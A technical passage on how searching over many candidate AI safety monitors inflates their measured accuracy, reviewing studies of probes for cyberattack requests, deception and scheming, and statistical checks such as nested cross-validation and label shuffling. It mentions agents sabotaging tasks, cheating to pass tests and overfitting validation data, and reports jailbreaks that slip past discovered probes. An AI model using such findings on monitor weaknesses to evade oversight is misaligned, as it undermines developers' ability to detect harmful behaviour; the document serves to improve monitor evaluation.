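For k submissions and n labels, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt prove that even for a fixed list, no method can do better in general than order (ln k/n)^(1/2). To guarantee a best score within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 adaptive submissions, with 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 43,000 labels at the most favourable margin, whereas a fixed list needs about 530. The Ladder also does not give accurate scores for submissions that don't improve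 on the best. This makes the guarantee possible, because under a standard assumption from cryptography no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers.

A second version of the Ladder needs no preset margin and reports an improvement only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against it with 4,000 labels, the attack inflated the score no more than picking the best of the same number of random submissions would. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as full scores. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm to the ranking but doesn't show that it was needed.

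The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for an error of ε grows as M/ε³ for M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee weakens in the same way if each member of a team gets their own Ladder on the same validation set and the members then share what they learn.

### Benchmarks that researchers reused for years

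Image classification is a natural place to test the effects of reuse, because researchers had tuned models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

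A drop this large could come from adaptive reuse or from harder images. Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to tell which. The newer models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so if reuse had caused the drop, their gains should have shrunk on the new data. But each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Small details of data collection could also explain the drop. Recht and colleagues could move average accuracy by 14 points by changing only how often crowd workers had to agree that an image fitted its class.

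The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, since harder images alone can produce them. Accurate models make few errors on either set, so they lose fewer points. Recht and colleagues get a better fit by converting accuracies to positions on a normal curve, where 84% is one standard deviation above 50%. On that scale, both the best and the worst CIFAR-10 models in their summary fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet the worst fell by 0.32 and the best by 0.36, a difference worth about 1.5 points of accuracy for the best model. These results suggest that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years, but they don't exclude a loss that affected every model equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

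Kaggle competitions usually avoid the problem of harder images because the company splits most test sets at random into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout, and a private part, which it uses only for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and the split in that one was not random. Among the top 10% of submissions, the gap was typically below one point.

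Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptive reuse would produce this pattern, although similarity between submissions could also distort the statistical test. Results looked much the same in another 40 competitions that used AUROC, the usual measure for monitors, but Kaggle had released only total scores for these, so the researchers couldn't calculate error bars.

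The largest competition is hard to interpret because Roelofs and colleagues report two sizes for its public set, 249,344 examples in the main text and 696 in the appendix. With 35,247 submissions, the competition would be very reassuring if that set were small.

### Why the damage was mild

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. Researchers who act only on clear improvements learn little about the test set.

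Another explanation is that the candidates resemble each other. Recht and colleagues noticed that neural networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) develops this explanation. Correlated scores shrink the winner's lead through the same effect. The number of classes may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical result that reuse causes less overfitting when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. The same paper found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs it examined.

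A more recent explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. If a few words are enough to tell a colleague how to rebuild a model, those words can't contain much information about individual validation examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude-based research agents on eight tasks, including language modelling and reward modelling. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. A fresh agent then tried to match that model's performance using only the training data and a short prompt describing the method. It largely succeeded with prompts of 32 tokens.

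In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each submission had beaten the previous best, and it did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. These one-bit answers also give a usable guarantee. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million different histories can precede the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the union bound over those histories is 4.7 points wide, compared with 2.4 points for the first submission.

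The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Short prompts did not reproduce these gains.

Agent-run searches can also suffer from ordinary noise. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, cite earlier work in which agents on Kaggle tasks would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final submission by test score. Picking by test score is an oracle choice, so part of the gap would exist even without overfitting. Their own system hides the labels from the agents, scores every candidate on the same data and keeps a separate set for the final choice. Its average leaderboard percentile rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to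 83.1 after 72 hours. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the decline that earlier work had called overfitting. The distinction matters less to a developer than it seems to, because noise alone is enough to cause selection bias.

### How monitor building differs

Some of this reassurance also applies to monitors. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, and a short recipe such as "layer 18, average over tokens, C = 0.1" can't encode much about individual examples. But while overestimating accuracy by one percentage point hardly matters on an image benchmark, underestimating a monitor's false positive rate by one point is an error ten times as large as the 0.1% rate that some developers allow.

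Validation sets for monitors are also much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive reuse, but Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set has about 500. The five Kaggle competitions with the largest gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers, had either small test sets or non-random splits. In one, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people. A monitor's validation set may well be similar, with thousands of transcripts from a handful of scenarios.

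Most monitors distinguish only two classes, so they don't get the protection that many classes may give. Their developers can also read the individual transcripts a monitor gets wrong, whereas a Kaggle participant sees only a total score and can't make targeted repairs. Suppose a prompted monitor raises five false alarms on 1,000 acceptable transcripts, and the developer reads all five and rewrites the prompt until they disappear. The measured false positive rate is now zero, but the true rate may hardly have changed. Keeping the prompt short doesn't by itself give a useful guarantee. For a 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use is 44 percentage points wide with 1,000 transcripts. They consider it loose because it treats every string of tokens, including nonsense, as equally likely.

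Automated search weakens the explanation that developers ignore small gains. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system chooses which candidates to modify by their rank, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as much as one of five points. Searches for monitors can work similarly. Kramár and colleagues, for example, looked for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite code and keep what scores well. Bertran and colleagues' experiments with agents show that automation need not cause overfitting, but their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. With 200 examples, the guarantee for 50 one-bit answers would widen from 4.7 points to 23.5 at the seventh improvement.

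## What large searches for monitors have found

Several groups have published searches for monitors along with results on separate test data. The most detailed account is from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's prompt, not on the model's reply. The researchers compared probes by their loss, a weighted average of error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

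### One hundred seeds for each probe

For each of ten architectures, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes that differed only in their random seed and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They then compared its test loss with that of the seed in the middle of the validation ranking. Choosing a seed this way reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across architectures, and by 0.003 for the median architecture. The average is higher because two unstable architectures accounted for about 70% of the total gain. For one architecture, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test loss than the middle one (0.086 against 0.084).

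The seed that did best on the test set was often much better than the one chosen by validation loss. Always choosing the best seed would have reduced test loss by 0.021 on average, and choosing by validation loss achieved about 36% of that reduction.

That percentage also gives a rough measure of how well validation loss predicts test loss. Suppose the two losses are jointly normal across seeds, with correlation r. A seed that is z standard deviations better than average on validation data is then expected to be rz standard deviations better on test data. The best of 100 seeds on validation data is about 2.51 standard deviations better than average, so its expected lead on test data is 2.51r. The oracle picks the best seed on test data, so its expected lead there is about 2.51. The ratio of the two leads is r, or about 0.36 here. This estimate is loose because each architecture supplied only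 one seed chosen by validation loss and one chosen by the oracle.

Sampling noise in the validation set is one reason for the weak correlation. The validation loss used 8,283 harmless prompts and 483 attacks, with weights of 50 and 5. If a probe flags 0.5% of the harmless prompts and misses 10% of the attacks, the standard error of its loss is

√((50/55)² × 0.005 × 0.995/8,283 + (5/55)² × 0.1 × 0.9/483) ≈ 0.0014

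The best of 100 equally good seeds with independent errors would appear better than it is by 2.51 times the standard deviation of those errors, or about 0.0036. This is as large as the median gain from choosing a seed. The true inflation is probably smaller because all the seeds shared the same validation examples.

The validation and test sets also differed on purpose. The harmless validation prompts contained no coding requests, while the ordinary short prompts in the test set were all about coding. The test set also included several kinds of attack missing from the validation set. A seed that beat another on the validation set could therefore do worse than it on the test set for reasons other than chance. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one. Some of the oracle's lead must also be luck, since its score is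 the best of 100 on the test set.

The choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens, a difference 13 times as large as the median gain from choosing a seed. (They describe both figures as results for the median seed, but the lowest median-seed loss in their detailed results is 0.027, which makes the ratio about 12.) They conclude that developers should search over architectures before spending much effort on seeds.

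Kramár and colleagues' ratio compares the gap between a very good and a poor architecture with the median gain from choosing among seeds. With the average gain of 0.008 instead, the ratio falls to about five. The linear probe may also have been weaker than it needed to be. When they repeated the comparison on public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. They attribute the difference to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Their best architectures reached 0.975, so the advantage over a well-trained linear probe was about 0.03, roughly three times the 0.011 gained by choosing the best seed by test score.

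### A search that writes its own architectures

Kramár and colleagues then automated the search with AlphaEvolve, starting from a simple attention probe. In one large run, AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, so a candidate could improve its score only by reducing the largest one.

The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and a perfect one, on the data used to track the run. But validation error fell by more than test error. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early drop came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to suit the particular weighting, so they trained several seeds for each candidate and combined the results. They also simulated a simplified search, in which each new program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error, to decide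 whether reducing noise further was worth the computing time.

They took two architectures from the run, an early one and the final one, and retrained both on the training data they had chosen for their other probes. The early one takes the highest-scoring token in each of several channels and learns how much weight to give each channel. The final one adds gates and extra penalties on the weights, and uses the lowest scores as well as the highest.

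The table compares them with the attention probe on test data. Its last three rows come from an earlier version of the loss, in which a missed attack counted a fifth as much. Kramár and colleagues dropped that version because it led to very high miss rates.

| | Starting attention probe | Early discovered probe | Final discovered probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
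| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Weighted test error, earlier loss | 0.94% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Reworded attacks missed, earlier loss | 47.6% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed, earlier loss | 1.7% | 51.5% | 47.3% |

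The last architecture has 28% less error than the starting probe under the final loss. Much of that improvement comes from catching attacks in very long prompts, most of which the starting probe missed. There is no improvement under the earlier loss. The benefit of searching 2,500 candidates therefore depends on how a developer weighs misses against false alarms, and AlphaEvolve had not optimised for either weighting.

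The test data were also not entirely new to the search. AlphaEvolve's validation score included some very long prompts, which the researchers otherwise reserved for testing. They think this did little harm, partly because the discovered architectures also did well on a different model with different data.

### Jailbreaks outside the search's score

Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks, which are published ways of rewording a harmful request so that a model complies, to attacks from their test set. They left these jailbreaks out of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting probe missed 2.4% of the reworded attacks, the early discovered probe missed 42.3% and the final one missed 11.3%. A developer who watched only the score being optimised would not have noticed the higher miss rates.

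However, the same probes missed fewer reworded attacks, which the search did not score: their miss rate fell from 43% to about 28%. Optimising for one set of errors therefore changed performance elsewhere in both directions, at least under the final loss. The loss also sets each probe's threshold and determines which seed wins. Under the earlier loss, the discovered probes were worse on both kinds of attack. Switching from the final loss to the earlier one raised the final probe's miss rate on jailbreaks from 11.3% to 47.3%. Miss rates at one threshold can't show whether the discovered probes ranked jailbreaks poorly or had the threshold in the wrong place. An AUROC on the jailbreaks would help separate the two.

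The error bars are wide, and many of those for different monitors overlap. For the overall test error, Kramár and colleagues estimated how much the result would change if they trained another 100 seeds and again kept the best. They fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses, drew 100 artificial seeds from it, and recorded the test loss of the seed with the lowest validation loss. They repeated this 20,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. In a similar resampling analysis, the final architecture found by the search beat the starting one at least 96% of the time, but it was no better than the researchers' best hand-designed architecture, which won 51% of the comparisons between the two.

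These intervals cover only variation between seeds. They don't include variation between AlphaEvolve runs, and a second run might have found architectures with different weaknesses. The miss rates on individual test sets have no intervals. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts were made by applying a fixed list of rewording methods to a much smaller number of attacks, so a probe that fails on one method may miss a large group of prompts at once. The jump from 2.4% to 42.3% is too large to be sampling noise in the prompts, but much of it could be due to which seed was selected.

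### Two thousand deception probes

Searching for a deception monitor is different because the developer must also choose which examples of deception to train on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combines a short factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations on the statement which instruction came before it. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer.

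The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Probes trained with the same instructions therefore performed similarly even when the layer, facts or tokens differed. The 2,000 candidates used only the few dozen instruction pairs that Natarajan and colleagues wrote, so the effective number of candidates for estimating selection bias was probably little more than a few dozen.

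They then fixed the other settings and compared instructions on ten deception datasets. A probe with instructions from earlier work had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The probe that did best on validation data reached 0.721. The researchers also used each dataset's own labels to pick the best of 16 probes for that dataset, and this oracle choice reached 0.797. Each of the 16 probes targeted one type of deception, such as evasion, forgery or a white lie.

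The validation set had 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each of three datasets. A standard approximation for the noise of an AUROC with n examples in each class is

standard error = √((A(1−A) + (n−1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²))/n²)

where A is the true AUROC. Q₁ is the chance that two random deceptive examples both score above a random honest one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random deceptive example scores above two random honest ones. They are roughly A/(2−A) and 2A²/(1+A). For A = 0.7 and n = 25, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, which gives a standard error of 0.074. Averaging over three such datasets reduces it to about 0.043.

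This is larger than the validation-chosen probe's 0.032 gain over the baseline. If 50 probes had been equally good and made independent errors, the winner's validation score would have been too high by 2.25 standard errors, or about 0.10. The reported 0.721 comes from other examples, so it isn't inflated in this way. But with this much noise, the search could easily have passed over a better probe.

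The validation examples came from three of the ten datasets used for testing, which gives the chosen probe some advantage on those three. One of them, AI Liar, is listed with 54 examples. If that was its size before the researchers set 50 aside, only four were left for testing. If two of those were honest and two deceptive, the AUROC without ties could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, because it would be based on four pairs.

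### How much of the oracle's gain is luck

The oracle had two advantages over the validation-chosen probe. It could use a different probe for each dataset, which may really help if different kinds of deception produce different patterns in the activations. It also chose probes by their test scores, which introduces selection bias. Its gain of 0.108 over the baseline includes the effects of both.

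The same approximation gives an upper estimate of the bias. One of the ten datasets, which tests whether a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, has about 84 honest and 125 deceptive examples. At an AUROC of 0.7, its standard error is 0.036. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 equally good probes would have a measured AUROC 0.063 above its true value.

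The 16 probes were not independent. Natarajan and colleagues sorted them into groups with similar scores, and the average correlation within the two largest groups was 0.85 and 0.53. If the noise in their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would fall to 0.045, and at 0.85 it would fall to about 0.025. If the probes were equally good, luck could therefore account for roughly a quarter to a little over half of the average gain on datasets of this size. Real differences between the probes would reduce that share further.

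There is good evidence that some probes really are better than others. Natarajan and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half ten times, each time finding the best of the 16 probes on one half and checking its rank on the other. The winner came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.69. The test covers only these 16 of the 2,000 probes. It measures whether ranks repeat but not how much AUROC the winner loses on the other half, which would directly estimate the selection bias.

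The agreement varied a lot between datasets. On the dataset about known facts, the same probe won in nine of the ten splits. The oracle also gained most on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.374 for the baseline, but the baseline was worse than guessing, and reversing its scores would have given 0.626. On a related dataset, in which the model repeats its lie when challenged, the oracle's AUROC was 0.727 against the baseline's 0.565, but the probe rankings in the two halves correlated at only 0.20. Picking the best of 16 equally good probes would add at most about 0.07 by luck on a dataset of this size, so most of the gain over the baseline may be real, but the data give little reason to prefer the particular probe that won.

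A developer can't make the oracle's choice in practice, but Natarajan and colleagues argue that knowing the type of deception in advance would be enough. To test this, they generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types. The probe designed for each dataset's type beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. On the other eight, at least three other probes did better. These results support matching a probe to a known threat, but they don't show that the match would reach 0.797 on the original datasets.

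### Searching over prompts and models

Searches over prompted monitors involve fewer candidates. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, an online research update, describes a two-stage search. The researchers wrote nine prompts and tested them all with GPT-4.1. They then combined parts of the best three into a new prompt and tested those four prompts with three language models. The search covered 18 different candidates, since three of the 12 combinations in the second stage had already been tested in the first.

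The winning monitor had an AUROC of 99.3% on the data used for the search, in which agents sabotaged tasks in simulated environments. Its AUROC fell to 93.9% on the test data, in which agents worked on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, and the unwanted behaviour was cheating to pass the tests.

Selection bias is unlikely to explain much of the 5.4-point drop. The best of 18 independent candidates is on average 1.82 standard errors above the mean, so the standard error would have to be about 3 points to explain the whole drop. For a monitor with a true AUROC of 94%, that would mean only about 35 examples in each class. The change from sabotage to cheating on tests is a more plausible cause.

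The search may not have improved performance on the test data by much. When a reader asked how an unoptimised monitor would have done, the developers replied that their first prompt had scored 93.5%, so the whole search gained 0.4 points. It may still have helped on sabotage, but the developers don't give the first prompt's score on that data.

The labels make even the 93.9% hard to interpret. The developers used other prompted language models to help label the test data, and these may miss the same subtle cases as the monitor. They first labelled the transcripts with a single prompt, then added more prompts after their finished monitor caught scheming that the labels had missed. This probably made the labels more accurate, but it also let the monitor's results influence the data used to test it. The developers acknowledge the bias and expect it to be small. In their example, 4% of the labels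 are wrong and the monitor agrees with the correct label on 60% of those, which would inflate accuracy by at most 0.8 points. They also left out some transcripts whose labels seemed doubtful, which may have made the test easier.

Storf and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether each attempt at sabotage had succeeded and excluding the roughly 49% that failed. A small follow-up to their prompt search used the open model Kimi K2.6. The best prompt raised partial AUROC on the test data by 0.19 over a minimal one. Further rewriting again added no significant gain, and neither did fine-tuning the model.

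The difference between 0.19 and 0.4 points probably reflects where each search started. The minimal prompt contained only a request for a suspicion score, while the first prompt in the other project was a deliberate attempt to detect scheming. The measures also differ, since partial AUROC covers only low false positive rates. Kramár and colleagues had a similar result with a prompt that coworkers had already refined. They wrote eight alternatives, some with instructions aimed at observed mistakes, and none had both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original. The alternatives mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other, which changing the threshold can also do.

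### When extra candidates don't help

To test whether a new group of candidates is worth adding to a search, a developer can run the search with and without the group, choose the candidate with the best validation score each time, and compare the two winners on the test set. The comparison uses the test set because adding candidates can never lower the best validation score, even when the new winner has a lower test score.

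In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 113 classification tasks. Their basic pool had five standard kinds of probe with ten settings each. They added probes on features from three sparse autoencoders, with either 16 or 128 features per probe. They chose the features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data. The researchers call the procedure a "quiver of arrows" because it tests whether an extra method helps someone who already has several.

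With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Replacing the previous winners with these probes slightly lowered average test AUROC, while the selected probes on the other 99 tasks stayed the same. Equally good replacements would have made no difference on average, so the fall suggests that the autoencoder probes were slightly worse on these 14 tasks and scored highest on validation by luck.

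Kantamneni and colleagues then made training harder, because they thought features tied to recognisable concepts might help when examples were scarce. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Autoencoder probes now won on as many as 40 tasks, but average test performance still didn't improve.

The researchers had earlier narrowed down the autoencoders by average test score, which should have favoured the autoencoder probes, and chosen the layer where the standard probes did best, which should have favoured the standard ones. An oracle choice, made with knowledge of the test scores, would probably have led to a different conclusion, because autoencoder probes did beat the standard ones on some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking from a large set of autoencoders by test score could have misled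 them into thinking the method worked.

The study's tasks included spotting front-page headlines and happy tweets, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for a particular monitor. The procedure is easy to repeat for any group of candidates, but a useful answer requires enough test data. The study had 113 tasks to average over, with a mean of 1,945 test examples each. A developer with one task and 100 test examples in each class would have a standard error of about 0.037 at an AUROC of 0.7. Even if the two winners' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.017, so the developer could miss a real gain of 0.02 or measure a gain that doesn't exist.

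## How to tell whether a monitor won by luck

After a search, a developer knows which monitor scored highest but not how much of its lead was luck. The most direct way to find out is to score that monitor on new labelled data. When data are scarce, the developer can reuse the existing data in ways that imitate a fresh test, or estimate how high the best score would be if all the candidates were equally good.

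### An untouched test set

A test set gives an unbiased score for the winning monitor if the developer uses it only once, however many candidates the search tried.

This method requires many labeled examples. By the earlier approximation for AUROC noise, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.90 needs about 510 unwanted and 510 acceptable examples for a 95% margin of error of 0.02. Confirming a low false positive rate takes many more. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 acceptable examples, its false positive rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 20,000 acceptable examples and at most 12 false alarms allowed, it would pass 79% of the time, while a monitor with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 4% of the time.

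Bailey, Borwein and colleagues argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) against relying on a test set when choosing trading strategies by their simulated past performance. They cite a rule of thumb that a test set should not be used with fewer than 1,000 observations, and point out that different test sets can lead to different conclusions. Researchers may also know beforehand how prices moved in the test period, much as a developer may have read the test transcripts while designing a monitor.

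Another objection to using a test set is that it doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried. That number matters only if the researcher resumes the search after a disappointing test score, which is adaptive reuse. Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the resulting overfitting to the test set, but their guarantees require far more labels.

### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation gives an inflated score when the developer uses the same folds to choose the winner and to report its performance. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

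1. Split the data into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to choose the features, settings and threshold.
3. Train the winner on those four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the monitor to deploy.

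*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that the average score across the outer folds estimates how well the search procedure performs, not how well any one monitor does. Each outer fold may have a different winner. If the winners come from very different layers, the search is unstable, although the probes may still be equally good.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of inner training runs as the product of the outer folds, the inner folds and the candidates. For the sweep of 336 probes counted earlier, five outer and five inner folds require 8,400 runs, compared with 1,680 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. This is practical for linear probes on stored activations but takes a lot of compute for fine-tuned classifiers. A prompted monitor has no weights to train, so the developer can store its score for each transcript and repeat the choice on different folds without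 new model calls.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. The developer runs ordinary cross-validation once and stores each candidate's predictions for the held-out examples. The developer then draws from these examples at random with replacement, picks the candidate that does best on the drawn examples, and scores it on the examples that were not drawn. Averaging these scores over many draws corrects for the winner's luck without retraining any candidate.

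Nesting matters less for choosing a monitor than for reporting how good it is. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that choosing rarely requires it. When reporting performance without nesting, the bias depends on the search and the data. It ranged from almost nothing to over a percentage point in Cawley and Talbot's comparison.

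*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no inflation in the scores of probes that detect whether a language model's statements are correct. The AUROC was 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 without it on one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 on another. Scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds, so the comparison could have missed an inflation of 0.01 or 0.02. The version without nesting also used one fixed setting instead of the best of the ten tried, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a developer reports the highest score.

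Nested cross-validation can also underestimate a monitor's performance. Suppose a developer has ten unwanted and ten acceptable examples and holds out one at a time for testing. The training data is 9/19 unwanted when the held-out example is unwanted and 10/19 when it is acceptable. A classifier that used only this share as its score would therefore score every unwanted example below every acceptable one, giving an AUROC of 0 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that nesting doesn't remove this bias. Using larger folds, each with the same share of unwanted examples, avoids it.

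### Shuffling the labels

If the labels had nothing to do with the data, the best candidate would still score above chance. With 25 unwanted and 25 acceptable examples, the best of 50 useless monitors with independent errors would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on average. A developer can measure this effect for a real search by shuffling the labels at random, running the whole search again and recording the best score. Repeating this B times shows how high the best score gets when there is no signal. The p-value is

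p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real score)/(B + 1)

With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. This requires 200 complete searches, or 336,000 training runs for the 336-probe sweep with five-fold cross-validation.

Shuffling the labels only after the search and retraining just the winner saves time, but it sets the threshold for significance too low. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) used a small simulation of health data from 40 people, with no real signal, to compare this method with repeating the whole search on the shuffled labels. When the search had eight candidates, retraining only the winner gave a false positive in 6 of 25 datasets (24%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 45%) at a nominal 5% level, while repeating the search did so in 1 of 25 (4%). The rates differed because repeating the search raised the 95th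 percentile of the shuffled AUROCs, which the winner has to exceed, from 0.667 to 0.719.

Each time the labels are shuffled, every step that uses them has to be repeated, including building folds with equal shares of each class. Alve at first kept the folds made from the real labels, and a single fixed classifier had an average AUROC of 0.471 on the shuffled labels. Making new folds for each shuffle raised the average to 0.499.

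If all transcripts from a scenario have the same label, the developer should shuffle labels between whole scenarios, so that each scenario's transcripts still share one label. Alve's data had a similar structure, with many recordings per person but only one label for each person. Tests that treated the recordings as independent found a signal in 70% to 80% of the datasets that had none, and adding more people didn't help.

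A version that needs much less computation works when the developer fixed the candidates in advance and trained them on separate data. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) describes a test that shuffles the outcomes, recalculates every candidate's score and compares the real best score with the best score in each shuffle. For monitors, this requires only stored scores and validation labels. The test isn't valid if the developer used validation results to create the candidates, because those candidates already depend on the real labels. The developer would then have to rerun the adaptive search for every shuffle.

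The test shows whether the search found any signal, not how accurate the winner is or whether it is better than the runner-up. The test is most useful for small datasets and difficult tasks. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 on a thousand examples would pass easily, even if its lead over the other candidates were entirely luck.

### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

A developer can test whether a search ranks candidates reliably by choosing the winner on half of the validation data and checking its rank on the other half. In Natarajan and colleagues' version of this test, the winner came first again 45% of the time. Bailey and colleagues divide the data into blocks, try every way of splitting the blocks into two equal groups, and measure the share of splits in which the winner on one half falls below the median on the other. They call this share the probability of backtest overfitting,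 where a backtest simulates a trading strategy on past prices.

Suppose four monitors each classify six blocks of 50 outputs, with each block from a different scenario. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Monitor | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 40 | 39 | 259 |
| B | 43 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 257 |
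| C | 42 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 44 | 43 | 255 |
| D | 40 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 41 | 245 |

Monitor A wins overall with 86.3% correct. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six blocks for choosing a monitor and leave the other three for testing it. If the developer chooses on blocks 1, 2 and 4, A wins with 133 correct answers, ahead of B with 130. On blocks 3, 5 and 6, A gets 126, behind C with 130 and B with 127. This puts A third out of four, so the split counts as a failure.

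| Monitor chosen | Number of splits | Below the median on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The probability of overfitting is therefore 17/20, or 85%. The chosen monitor averages 87.8% on the blocks used to choose it but 83.8% on the others, below the 84.7% that a monitor picked at random would average there. A's lead comes entirely from the first three scenarios, and a different mix would have produced a different winner.

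The 85% does not mean that choosing by score is much worse than choosing at random. If candidates are equally good and their noise is independent, the winner falls below the median 50% of the time on average. But in a single dataset, if a candidate's total is fixed, doing better on one half means doing worse on the other. This effect is strong here because monitors A, B and C have nearly equal totals. In one simulation, Bailey and colleagues found a probability close to 100% for 100 strategies with no skill, because they had adjusted each strategy's average return over the whole dataset to exactly zero.

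In their other simulations, they gave one of the 100 strategies a real advantage, a positive Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability). With a ratio of 1 and 1,000 observations, the probability of overfitting was 70% to 80%. Doubling the observations lowered it to between 40% and 50%, while doubling the number of strategies raised it slightly. With a ratio of 2 and 1,000 observations, it was 10% to 20%.

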